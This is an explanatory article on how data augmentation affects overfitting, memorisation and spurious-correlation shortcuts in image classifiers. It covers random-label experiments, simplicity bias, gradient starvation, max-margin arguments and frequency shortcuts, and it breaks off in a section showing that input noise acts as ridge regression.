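# Data augmentation and its effect on overfitting, spurious correlations and memorisation in deep neural networks

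## What augmentation, overfitting, memorisation and spurious correlation mean

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples, usually under the original labels. A photograph of a cow still shows a cow after someone mirrors it or shifts it by a few pixels, so an image classifier can train on every version without further labelling. The technique is old. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, added nine times as many distorted digits as originals to their training set. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition, trained on random patches of photographs with shifted colours.

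Augmentation usually raises accuracy on new data. Researchers disagree about why, and people often make the disagreement harder to follow by conflating overfitting, memorisation and spurious correlation. Overfitting concerns how well a model performs, while memorisation concerns how much it depends on individual examples. A spurious correlation is a property of the data and exists before anyone trains a model.

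### The training loss and the augmented risk

A classifier is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x). In a deep neural network, f has many adjustable parameters, often millions. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number for how far the prediction lies from the correct label y, and it is close to zero when the network gives the correct label with high confidence. Training adjusts the parameters to shrink the total loss over the training examples:

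Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here i runs over the examples. Dividing this total by the number of examples gives the training loss, also known as the empirical risk. A developer ultimately cares about the risk, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, which cannot be computed exactly from a finite sample. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, define the generalisation gap as the risk minus the empirical risk. In practice, people more often quote training accuracy minus accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training.

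Augmentation replaces each term of the sum with an average:

Σᵢ Eₜ[ L(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

Here t is a transformation, such as "shift three pixels to the left", that the training program draws at random from a set the developer chose. The altered input is t(xᵢ), yᵢ is the unchanged label, and Eₜ is the average over the random draws. This sum is the augmented risk. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly more general form in which the transformation may also alter the label.

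Each time an example comes up, the program draws one transformation and applies it. Over many passes through the data, these draws approximate the average, which no one computes in full. Small images can repeat exactly, although the usual rationale, as Hardt and Recht give it, is that the model never encounters exactly the same data point twice. A common recipe for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, pads each image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a 32-by-32 window. That allows 81 positions, or 162 with mirroring, so a run of a few hundred passes will repeat some of them.

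A network with a low augmented risk gives the right answer on most transformed copies of its training examples. Minimising this risk therefore encourages invariance, where the network gives the same output for an input and its transformed copies, but does not guarantee it. Some architectures have an invariance built in, so it holds for every input, whereas augmentation encourages it only on copies of the training examples.

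### Kinds of augmentation

| Kind | What it does to an example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | Cuts out a random patch and sometimes mirrors it | Same |
| Colour change | Shifts brightness, contrast, saturation or hue | Same |
| Added noise | Adds a small random number to every pixel | Same |
| Cutout | Blanks out a random square | Same |
| Mixup | Blends two images in a random ratio | Blended in the same ratio |
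| Automatic policies | Apply whichever operations, at whichever strengths, a search procedure has selected | Depends on the operations |
| Style or background replacement | Repaints the textures, or puts the object in front of another scene | Same |
| Token replacement, in text | Swaps some words for synonyms or related words | Same, if the meaning survives |

Most augmentation methods assume that the change leaves the correct label the same, and the developer has to make sure it does. Mixup is an exception, since it also mixes the labels, so a picture that is 70% cow and 30% camel is labelled "0.7 cow, 0.3 camel". Preserving the label is harder than it looks with text. Wang and colleagues illustrate token replacement with a sentence about people who pretend to understand modern art. Swapping in a synonym gives "contemporary art", which is harmless, but a method that picks words with similar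 statistical profiles gives "modern literature", which changes the claim. Changes to images can also make the label wrong, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. An operation can also suit some classes and not others. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) cites earlier work in which augmentation raised accuracy on certain classes while lowering it on others.

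### Overfitting

A model overfits when it fits the training set in ways that make its performance on new data worse. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives a small example in which a network learns to tell noisy drawings of plus signs from noisy circles, with 12 training images and 150 held back for checking. The loss on the held-back images fell to 0.456 by the 277th pass, then climbed to 0.573 by the 400th, while the training loss kept falling towards zero. The network was therefore overfitting in the strict sense during those last 123 passes. It finished with 100% accuracy on the training images and 72.7% on the held-back images. Adding 20 randomly flipped and rotated copies of each training image raised accuracy on the held-back images to 95.3%.

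The toy example probably overstates the benefit of augmentation, since flips and small rotations cover many of the ways one drawn circle differs from another. On real photographs of cats and trucks, with 40 training images of each, the same augmentation raised Birchfield's average only from 78.8% to 80.6%.

Perfect training accuracy is not overfitting in itself. Hardt and Recht report results for an Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It reached 100% training accuracy both with and without random crops, but cropping raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, which narrowed the generalisation gap from about 14 points to about 11. A small gap does not show that a model is good either, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

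### Memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure memorisation one example at a time. For example i in a training set S, the memorisation score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

where h is a trained network, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random starting values of the parameters. Suppose networks label a certain photograph correctly 90% of the time when it was in their training set and 20% of the time when it was not. Its score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An ordinary cow in an ordinary meadow, which networks get right 99% of the time either way, scores zero. So a network can fit an example perfectly without having memorised it in this sense.

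Measuring the score directly would mean leaving out each example in turn and retraining many times, which comes to millions of runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, so that each example was in the training data for some networks but not others. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples they looked at were a mixture of unusual pictures and labelling mistakes.

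Training even a few thousand networks takes a lot of computing, so many studies instead use membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. The simplest version guesses that it was if the model's confidence is above a threshold, because models tend to give more confident predictions on examples they trained on. Membership inference is an imperfect substitute, as Li and colleagues found that several widely used attacks were worse at identifying highly memorised examples than barely memorised ones.

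### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and the cow on the beach

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut occurs when a trained model bases its decisions on such a feature. The two differ because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model ignores.

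The standard example of a spurious correlation is the one between cows and green pasture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but failed to name the cows in two pictures taken on beaches. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network trained on them can learn to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future as it did in the past.

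A spurious correlation can exist in the world, as this one does, because cows stand on grass more often than on sand. It can also come from how someone collected the data, for example if a photographer signed only the cow pictures. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. For a habitat classifier, the grass would be the core feature, meaning the one that determines the label wherever the model is used, and the cow would be the spurious feature.

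In an invented example, a collection holds 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. If a random fifth of the photographs is held back as a test set, a model that uses only the background scores about 95% on both the training and test sets. The generalisation gap is negligible and the model has memorised nothing, yet it gets every cow on sand wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues blame the random shuffling, which gives both sets the same mix of backgrounds and so discards information about what changes from one place to another.

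Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, reveals the failure. It is zero for the background-only model, though real networks are seldom that extreme. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports 97.3% average accuracy and 72.6% worst-group accuracy for an ordinarily trained network on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds.

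Splitting the test set by location also works. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, augmented with random crops, flips and colour distortion. It mislabelled 19.06% of images from familiar camera locations and 41.04% from new locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal roughly halved both error rates, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high, so background cannot be the whole explanation for the gap.

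Memorisation can be harmless in the cow example. Suppose a network recognises cows by their shape, and its training set contains a single Highland cow, with hair hanging over its eyes. If that photograph has the score of 0.7 from the earlier calculation, the network has memorised it, but its other predictions need not suffer. The network may even be more likely to recognise the next Highland cow, since Feldman and Zhang found that removing high-scoring ImageNet examples reduced test accuracy more than removing an equal number at random.

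A cow on sand could have the same score of 0.7, and memorising that example can do damage. Bayat and colleagues built a small artificial version of the problem. Each input had a core feature (the animal) and a spurious feature (the background), which was easier to learn and matched the label 90% of the time. In one condition, each input also had its own unique noise values. Without the noise, the model learned the background first, then had to use the animal to get the remaining 10% right. With the noise, it memorised the exceptions by their noise values, and the training loss reached zero, so training no longer pushed the model to use the animal. They prove that, given enough noise dimensions and a strong enough spurious feature, a linear model's predictions on new examples almost always follow the background. The proof shows that this can happen, but only experiments can show how often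 it happens in large networks.

### Four views of what augmentation does

The augmented risk specifies what training minimises, but not what the network learns as a result. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) points out that pulling altered copies of an image towards the same internal response does not determine how the network responds to unaltered images. The paper compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations, using the same 10,000 unaltered test images, and found that the responses had moved in different directions depending on the kind of augmentation.

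Researchers have offered four broad accounts of what augmentation does, and more than one may be true at once. The first, the smoothing view, is that augmentation penalises functions whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. The second, the symmetry view, is that it shows the network which changes don't affect the label, so one labelled example can partly substitute for many. The third is that augmentation changes which features the network learns by making some of them harder to use. The fourth and most sceptical is that it protects a network only against changes resembling the ones in training. If so, mirroring images of cows on grass would not help the network recognise a cow on a beach.

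## Why networks trained without regularisation fit noise and rely on spurious patterns

Regularisation is anything a developer adds to training to improve performance on new data rather than to lower the training loss. Augmentation is one form. Two others are weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's internal units at each training step.

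Networks trained without regularisation can fit labels that contain no pattern. When the data do contain patterns, the same networks often rely on the easiest one to learn and make little use of the others. These two failings act together in the cases where such a shortcut does the most harm.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers after replacing every training label with a random one. A photograph of a cow might be labelled "truck" and keep that label throughout training. Nothing in the images predicts such labels, so a network can lower its training loss only by fitting each image individually. They changed no other setting and expected training to stall, or at least to slow substantially.

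Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network from the previous section reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes gives. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels without being tuned for the task. Almost all of this fitting is memorisation as measured by Feldman and Zhang's score. A network that never saw a given CIFAR-10 image would predict its random label about one time in ten, so the image would score about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

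The networks also fitted images of pure random noise, and began to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. According to the paper, this is probably because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same class do, which makes them easier to label differently. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal while also fitting the noise.

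A short proof in the same paper accounts for the capacity. It constructs a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that can fit any labels whatever on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that comes to about 103,000 weights, and the small Inception had 1.65 million. The construction works as follows:

1. A fixed set of d weights turns each image into a single number, so that every image sits at its own point on a line.
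2. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold. It outputs zero for points to the left of the threshold and a steadily rising value for points to the right. The thresholds alternate with the images along the line.
3. The leftmost image activates only one unit, so that unit's output weight alone decides the image's label. The next image activates two units, and the second unit's weight corrects whatever the first one gets wrong. The same step repeats until every image has the required label.

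These results undercut the textbook explanation that trained models work on new data because they are too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random labels, and a low value guarantees a small generalisation gap. For these networks the value is close to its maximum of 1, so it provides no useful guarantee. Under the same training procedure, the small Inception has a gap of about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, so the explanation for the difference has to involve the data.

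### Accuracy with regularisers on and off

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on the true labels with and without the regularisers. The table gives the main results, with two random-label runs and a plain fully connected network for comparison.

| Network and data | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, ImageNet | Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
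| Inception, ImageNet | Augmentation only | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| Inception, ImageNet | Weight decay only | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| Inception, ImageNet | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception, ImageNet, random labels | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random crops and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random crops only | 100% | 89.31% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay only | 100% | 86.03% |
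| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10, random labels | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 52.39% |

On ImageNet, augmentation alone added 13 points of test accuracy and weight decay alone added 7. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that augmentation is considerably more powerful than weight decay, but the final figures probably exaggerate the difference. The run with weight decay alone had peaked at 72.57% earlier in training, almost level with augmentation's final figure, before losing more than five points. Early stopping would have kept most of those points, although a peak chosen using the test set always somewhat overstates accuracy. The run with no regularisers also declined, from 63.16% to 59.80%, so both runs were overfitting in the strict sense. The researchers saw no such decline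 on CIFAR-10.

A network trained without any regulariser still reached 59.80% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" therefore concludes that regularisers are unlikely to be the fundamental reason networks generalise. Architecture made a bigger difference. The small Inception and the fully connected network both fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly without regularisers, but their test accuracies differed by 33 points. Many functions fit the training set, and performance on new data depends on which one training finds.

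"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" states in its abstract that networks can fit random labels even with explicit regularisation. The evidence comes from weight decay and dropout, though AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. None of the random-label runs in the paper's tables used augmentation, so they don't show whether random crops would have prevented the networks from fitting the labels.

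### Patterns come before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found several signs that networks do not fit real data the way they fit random labels, one example at a time, although in principle they could. They trained 100 networks from different random starting points for a single pass through the data. With real images, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, as one would expect if some examples fit a common pattern and others do not. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

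Their most informative experiment gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labelled held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The learned functions also became more complex, as measured by the number of held-out images for which an imperceptible change to the pixels could alter the predicted class. This number rose steeply as the networks fitted the noise.

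The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes the tendency of networks to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones to the way gradients add up. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and each training step follows the average gradient over a batch of examples. If 20 out of 100 photographs of cows are mislabelled "camel", then for a parameter that responds to horns, 80 photographs push towards "cow" and 20 towards "camel", leaving a net push of 60 towards the right answer. A feature unique to one mislabelled photograph, such as a speck in one corner, gets a push from that photograph alone. The 20 mislabelled photographs make up most of the gradient only after the network has learned to classify the other 80 correctly and with confidence, because those 80 then contribute very little.

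Arpit and colleagues also tested which regularisers slow the fitting of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. Dropout did best, particularly when combined with adversarial training, which trains on images altered to mislead the network. The tests included random pixel noise, but not crops or flips.

A pattern that many examples share can still be the wrong one to learn. In the previous section's invented collection of cows and camels, 95% of the cows stand on grass, so almost as many examples reinforce "green means cow" as "horns mean cow". Once a network has learned the colour rule, a cow on sand is much like a mislabelled camel, because its label contradicts the rule.

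### Why a shortcut wins when the core feature is perfect

A network has good reason to use a shortcut that adds information, such as the grass around a half-hidden animal. But Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that in many benchmarks the core feature alone determines the label. In Waterbirds, that feature is the bird's body. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits often used for telling blond hair from dark, it is the hair colour in the picture. The best possible predictor on the training data would then ignore the shortcut, and a network could drive its training loss to zero without it, yet networks still rely on it. Researchers have given three explanations, which overlap but lead to somewhat different predictions.

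#### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between simple and complex features with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone works well except on polar bears, while shape would work better but is much harder to compute. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use that feature as well as possible. If every positive example has a value above 0.1 and every negative one a value below −0.1, one piece is enough. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands along the scale, which the paper calls a 5-slab feature, the boundary needs four pieces.

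Their synthetic datasets contained one simple, single-cut feature and many slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers randomly shuffled one set of features between test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slabs at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks could still learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple feature. The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. All four image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

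In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab still predicted it perfectly. The networks used the simple feature anyway and scored about 95% on the test set, although 100% was attainable. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. Since they were not using the slabs, they must have individually fitted most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong.

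This is strong evidence about artificial data, but features in photographs are rarely so cleanly separated, and nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise a cow's shape. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work on simplicity bias relied on partly synthetic datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They define one and establish the bias under that definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

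#### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, can lead a network to rely on a spurious pattern that it learns early. For two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1, and let the network output a score f(x) whose sign is its prediction. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and that example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5, roughly 75 times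 smaller. So if the network quickly learns to use background colour and reaches a margin of 5 on most photographs of cows, those photographs almost stop contributing to the gradient, and the network learns little from the horns and hooves in them.

One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two features differ in strength and occur in overlapping sets of examples. The proof assumes two classes, two features and an extremely wide network that behaves almost like a linear model, so they also tested ordinary networks experimentally. On CelebA, a network trained in the ordinary way classified 94.61% of the test images correctly, but only 40.35% of those showing blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training set.

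Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores to keep any example's margin from growing very large. It raised accuracy on blond men to 83.24% and lowered the average to 91.64%. On a version of MNIST with coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes of the digits, which could outweigh the colour because its colour-based predictions were less extreme.

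The CelebA result is more relevant to this puzzle, because in the coloured-digit data colour really is the better predictor during training. A quarter of the labels there are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the training label 75% of the time and colour about 85%. The paper also warns that every method it compares on the coloured-digit task was tuned on the test data, so its results on that task show how far one can control which features a network learns, but are not a fair estimate of performance in use.

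Pezeshki and colleagues add that gradient starvation is often beneficial. If the dominant feature remains predictive in new data, failing to learn the weaker features keeps the network from overfitting to them. This may partly explain why networks without regularisers perform as well as they do.

#### The max-margin solution

The remaining explanation concerns which parameters training reaches when several sets separate the training data perfectly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) answers this for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient descent tends towards the direction of the max-margin solution, while the overall size of the weights keeps growing. The max-margin solution is the weights w with the smallest length √(w₁² + w₂² + …) that give every training example a margin of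 at least 1.

A two-feature example shows why this favours a shortcut. Let the core feature be +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and let the shortcut be +2 on grass and −2 on sand. Suppose every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. A cow is then the pair (1, 2) and a camel is (−1, −2). If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to the size of their features, so they stay in the ratio 1 to 2 throughout. Take the weights to be (1, 2). The score for a cow on grass is

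1×1 + 2×2 = 5

and for a cow on sand it is

1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3.

The model classifies the cow on sand as a camel, even though the core feature is a perfect predictor and has a positive weight. Weights of (5, 0) would also give every training cow a score of 5, and would classify the cow on sand correctly. But that weight vector has length 5, whereas (1, 2) has length √5, or about 2.24. Relying on the shortcut gives the same margin with a shorter weight vector, because each unit of weight on the shortcut moves the score twice as far. The core feature gets less weight because its values are smaller, even though it is just as good a predictor.

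With only these two features, a single training photograph of a cow on sand would remove the shortcut. The weights would then have to satisfy both w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the pair with the smallest norm that does so is (1, 0), which gives the background no weight. Real datasets usually contain such exceptions, so there must be another reason why networks trained on them still rely on shortcuts.

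Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One core feature predicted the label perfectly, a shortcut feature ten times as large matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random numbers. Training accuracy reached 100%, but on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, accuracy stayed below 50% even after 50,000 passes. The model had used the shortcut for the examples where it matched the label and the random numbers to fit the exceptions. Bayat and colleagues found the same combination in their artificial cow problem. The linear model here had fewer parameters than training examples, so excess capacity does not explain the result.

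The random numbers let the model fit an exception with little effect on other examples. Suppose the model sets its noise weights equal to one exception's own noise values, multiplied by the sign of its label. The margin on that exception then rises by the sum of 298 squared random numbers, which is about 298. The margin on any other example changes by a sum of 298 products that are as often negative as positive, so the change is typically only about √298, or 17. Puli and colleagues prove that with enough noise features and a large enough shortcut, the max-margin solution gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature, and accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than guessing. They propose a loss that starts to rise again once an example's margin passes a chosen threshold. This evens out the margins, and in their linear problem only the core feature can give every example the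 same margin.

The max-margin account is hard to reconcile with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the slab features even though using them would have widened the margin. Pezeshki and colleagues partly resolve this by noting that the max-margin results for deep networks concern distances between the network's internal responses, where the margin can be wide even if it is narrow between the images themselves. The accounts still differ in how much influence the core feature keeps, since weights of (1, 2) leave it some and extreme simplicity bias leaves it none. The CelebA network falls in between, because it labelled 40.35% of blond men correctly, whereas a model that relied only on gender would have labelled them all dark-haired.

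### One-pixel shortcuts

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested how small a shortcut can be by changing a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image. All images of a class got the same extreme colour at the same position, which the researchers chose with a quick search so that the change would be large and consistent across the class. A person would hardly notice the change. A ResNet-18, a widely used image network, scored 94.01% on the normal test set after ordinary training and 15.56% after training on the altered images.

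A network trained on the clean data classified the altered training images with 99.52% accuracy, so the images still contained almost all the information needed to classify them. To test the network trained on the altered images, the researchers moved the altered pixels onto pictures of other classes, and in 72.43% of cases it predicted the class associated with the pixel. A pixel at an extreme value behaves much like the large shortcut in the arithmetic above, except that here it always matches the label, so there are no exceptions to fit.

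These runs already used random crops and flips, which move the pixel around the image, but the network still relied on it. The abstract states that strong augmentation cannot remove the shortcut either, yet the paper's results show that it can recover some of the lost accuracy. Cutout, which blanks out squares of the image, brought test accuracy back up to 61.68%. Adding RandAugment, which applies random operations such as rotations and colour changes, raised it to 79.70%. Accuracy recovered less when the researchers altered more pixels. RandAugment alone gave 71.18% with one altered pixel per image, but 46.45% with two.

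### Two senses of frequency

Findings about which patterns networks learn first seem to conflict. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network to reproduce a sum of sine waves. It learned the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. This suggests that networks favour low frequencies, a tendency known as spectral bias. Yet other researchers have found image classifiers that rely on fine detail, which is high-frequency.

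"Frequency" has a different meaning in each of the two findings. In spectral bias, it is how quickly the output of the function the network computes changes as the input changes. Spatial frequency is a property of a single image, and means how quickly brightness changes from one place to the next.

How rapidly a function varies as the image changes is separate from which spatial frequencies it uses within the image. For example, a function that multiplies the pixels by a fine checkerboard of +1s and −1s and adds up the results is linear. Its output changes smoothly as the image changes, so spectral bias should favour it, but it responds to the finest texture and barely to broad shapes. Another function might use only the picture's average brightness, which is the lowest spatial frequency, and switch between "cow" and "camel" ten times on the way from black to white. This function varies rapidly,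 and Shah and colleagues would call it a slab that needs ten cuts. A network can therefore learn slowly varying functions first and still rely on texture. Spectral bias also fits the finding that networks fit noise late in training, since fitting random labels requires different outputs for very similar images.

Several kinds of experiment provide evidence that networks use fine detail. In *Measuring the Tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) removed some spatial frequencies from the images of two datasets while leaving the objects recognisable to people. Networks trained on one version lost up to 28% in accuracy on another, and much deeper networks did little better. In *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Haohan Wang and colleagues (2020) separated CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part,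 which looks to a person much like the original, and a high-frequency part, which is almost unrecognisable. On some images, a trained network classified the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such details are useful for classification. For example, they changed the pixels of a dog photograph very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then relabelled it "cat". They trained a new network on a whole dataset of such images, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person. The new network still classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns associated with real cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they predict the label but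 can be reversed by a tiny, deliberate change to the image. They are not spurious in the way that grass is, because they also predict the label on ordinary test images.

### Frequency shortcuts in current image models

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) extended this kind of analysis to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they searched for a small set of spatial frequencies, about 5% of the total, from which a trained model could still recognise the class. The search starts with large blocks of frequencies, keeps the combinations that give the lowest loss, and then divides those into smaller blocks to search again. The researchers then erased all other frequencies from the test images and counted how many images the model still recognised.

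A ResNet-18 recognised 94% of "window screen" images from the selected frequencies alone but only 66% from the full images, so the rest of the image lowered its accuracy. No other class exceeded 90% on the selected frequencies, and many were close to zero. On this evidence, extreme reliance on a narrow set of frequencies is uncommon in ImageNet models, though the search is random and incomplete and may have missed some strong cases.

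The paper also uses "shortcut" more loosely than usual, to mean any small set of frequencies that is enough for recognition, whether or not those frequencies still predict the label in other data. A fine mesh, for example, is arguably what makes something a window screen, which would make it a core feature.

Wang and colleagues compared classes that had frequency shortcuts with classes that did not, using test sets with different kinds of distribution shift. Models did better on the shortcut classes when the test images kept their texture, as in ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and weather effects. They did worse on the shortcut classes in ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. The model with the strongest frequency shortcuts, a compact transformer, scored 57.73% on ImageNet-C, against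 48.85% for a ResNet-50 with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the transformer used the frequencies without giving up other features. This agrees with the gradient starvation account, in which the harm comes from what a network fails to learn.

Networks can also rely on spurious broad features in tasks where they should learn fine texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied such tasks, including classifying tissue under a microscope, identifying fabrics, and recognising types of ground. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest spatial frequencies, which the paper attributes to shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies from both the training and test images and retraining from scratch raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on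 images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where objects have distinctive shapes, the gain was only 0.6%.

The networks improved when they lost access to the feature, so this is better evidence of a harmful shortcut than recognition from a few frequencies. It also extends the central result of Shah and colleagues beyond synthetic data, because the networks had used a simple feature instead of one that predicted the label better, even without any distribution shift.

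Şirin and colleagues tested large pretrained models by keeping each model's internal features fixed and training only a final layer for the new task. On ground types, removing the lowest frequencies improved the accuracy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, by up to 1.5%. It made little difference at first to DINOv3, a successor with about ten times as many parameters, and sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. On satellite photographs and pictures of galaxies, where both shape and texture matter, removing the lowest frequencies lowered the accuracy of networks trained from scratch by about 1% on ordinary images and raised it by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones. The low frequencies in these images contained useful information, but the networks relied on them too heavily.

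## The view that augmentation smooths the learned function

A network can fit a training image perfectly and still change its prediction when the pixels change slightly. On the smoothing view, augmentation helps because it penalises such behaviour. If every slightly altered copy of a cow photograph must be labelled "cow", a function that spikes at the original and drops away beside it has a high augmented risk. Networks fitting random labels need many such spikes, so the penalty should be greater for fitting noise than for learning patterns. The argument is clearest for random pixel noise, where the penalty can be derived in a few lines.

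### Noise as ridge regression

Take a linear model that predicts w·x and has a squared-error loss. Add to each input a random vector ε whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance s². The error on a noisy copy is

(w·x + w·ε − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because ε has mean zero, and the last term becomes s²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Over n examples the augmented risk is therefore

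Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + n·s²·‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, the linear version of weight decay. The result is exact for linear regression, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out, so it holds for strong noise as well as weak.

With a single input whose mean square is 1, the best weight without noise is the mean of xy. Noise with s² = 0.25 adds 0.25w² to the mean squared error, so the best weight is now the w for which 1.25w equals the mean of xy. This is 1/1.25 = 0.8 of its former value. On a graph, the noise spreads each data point sideways, so the best-fitting line is flatter.

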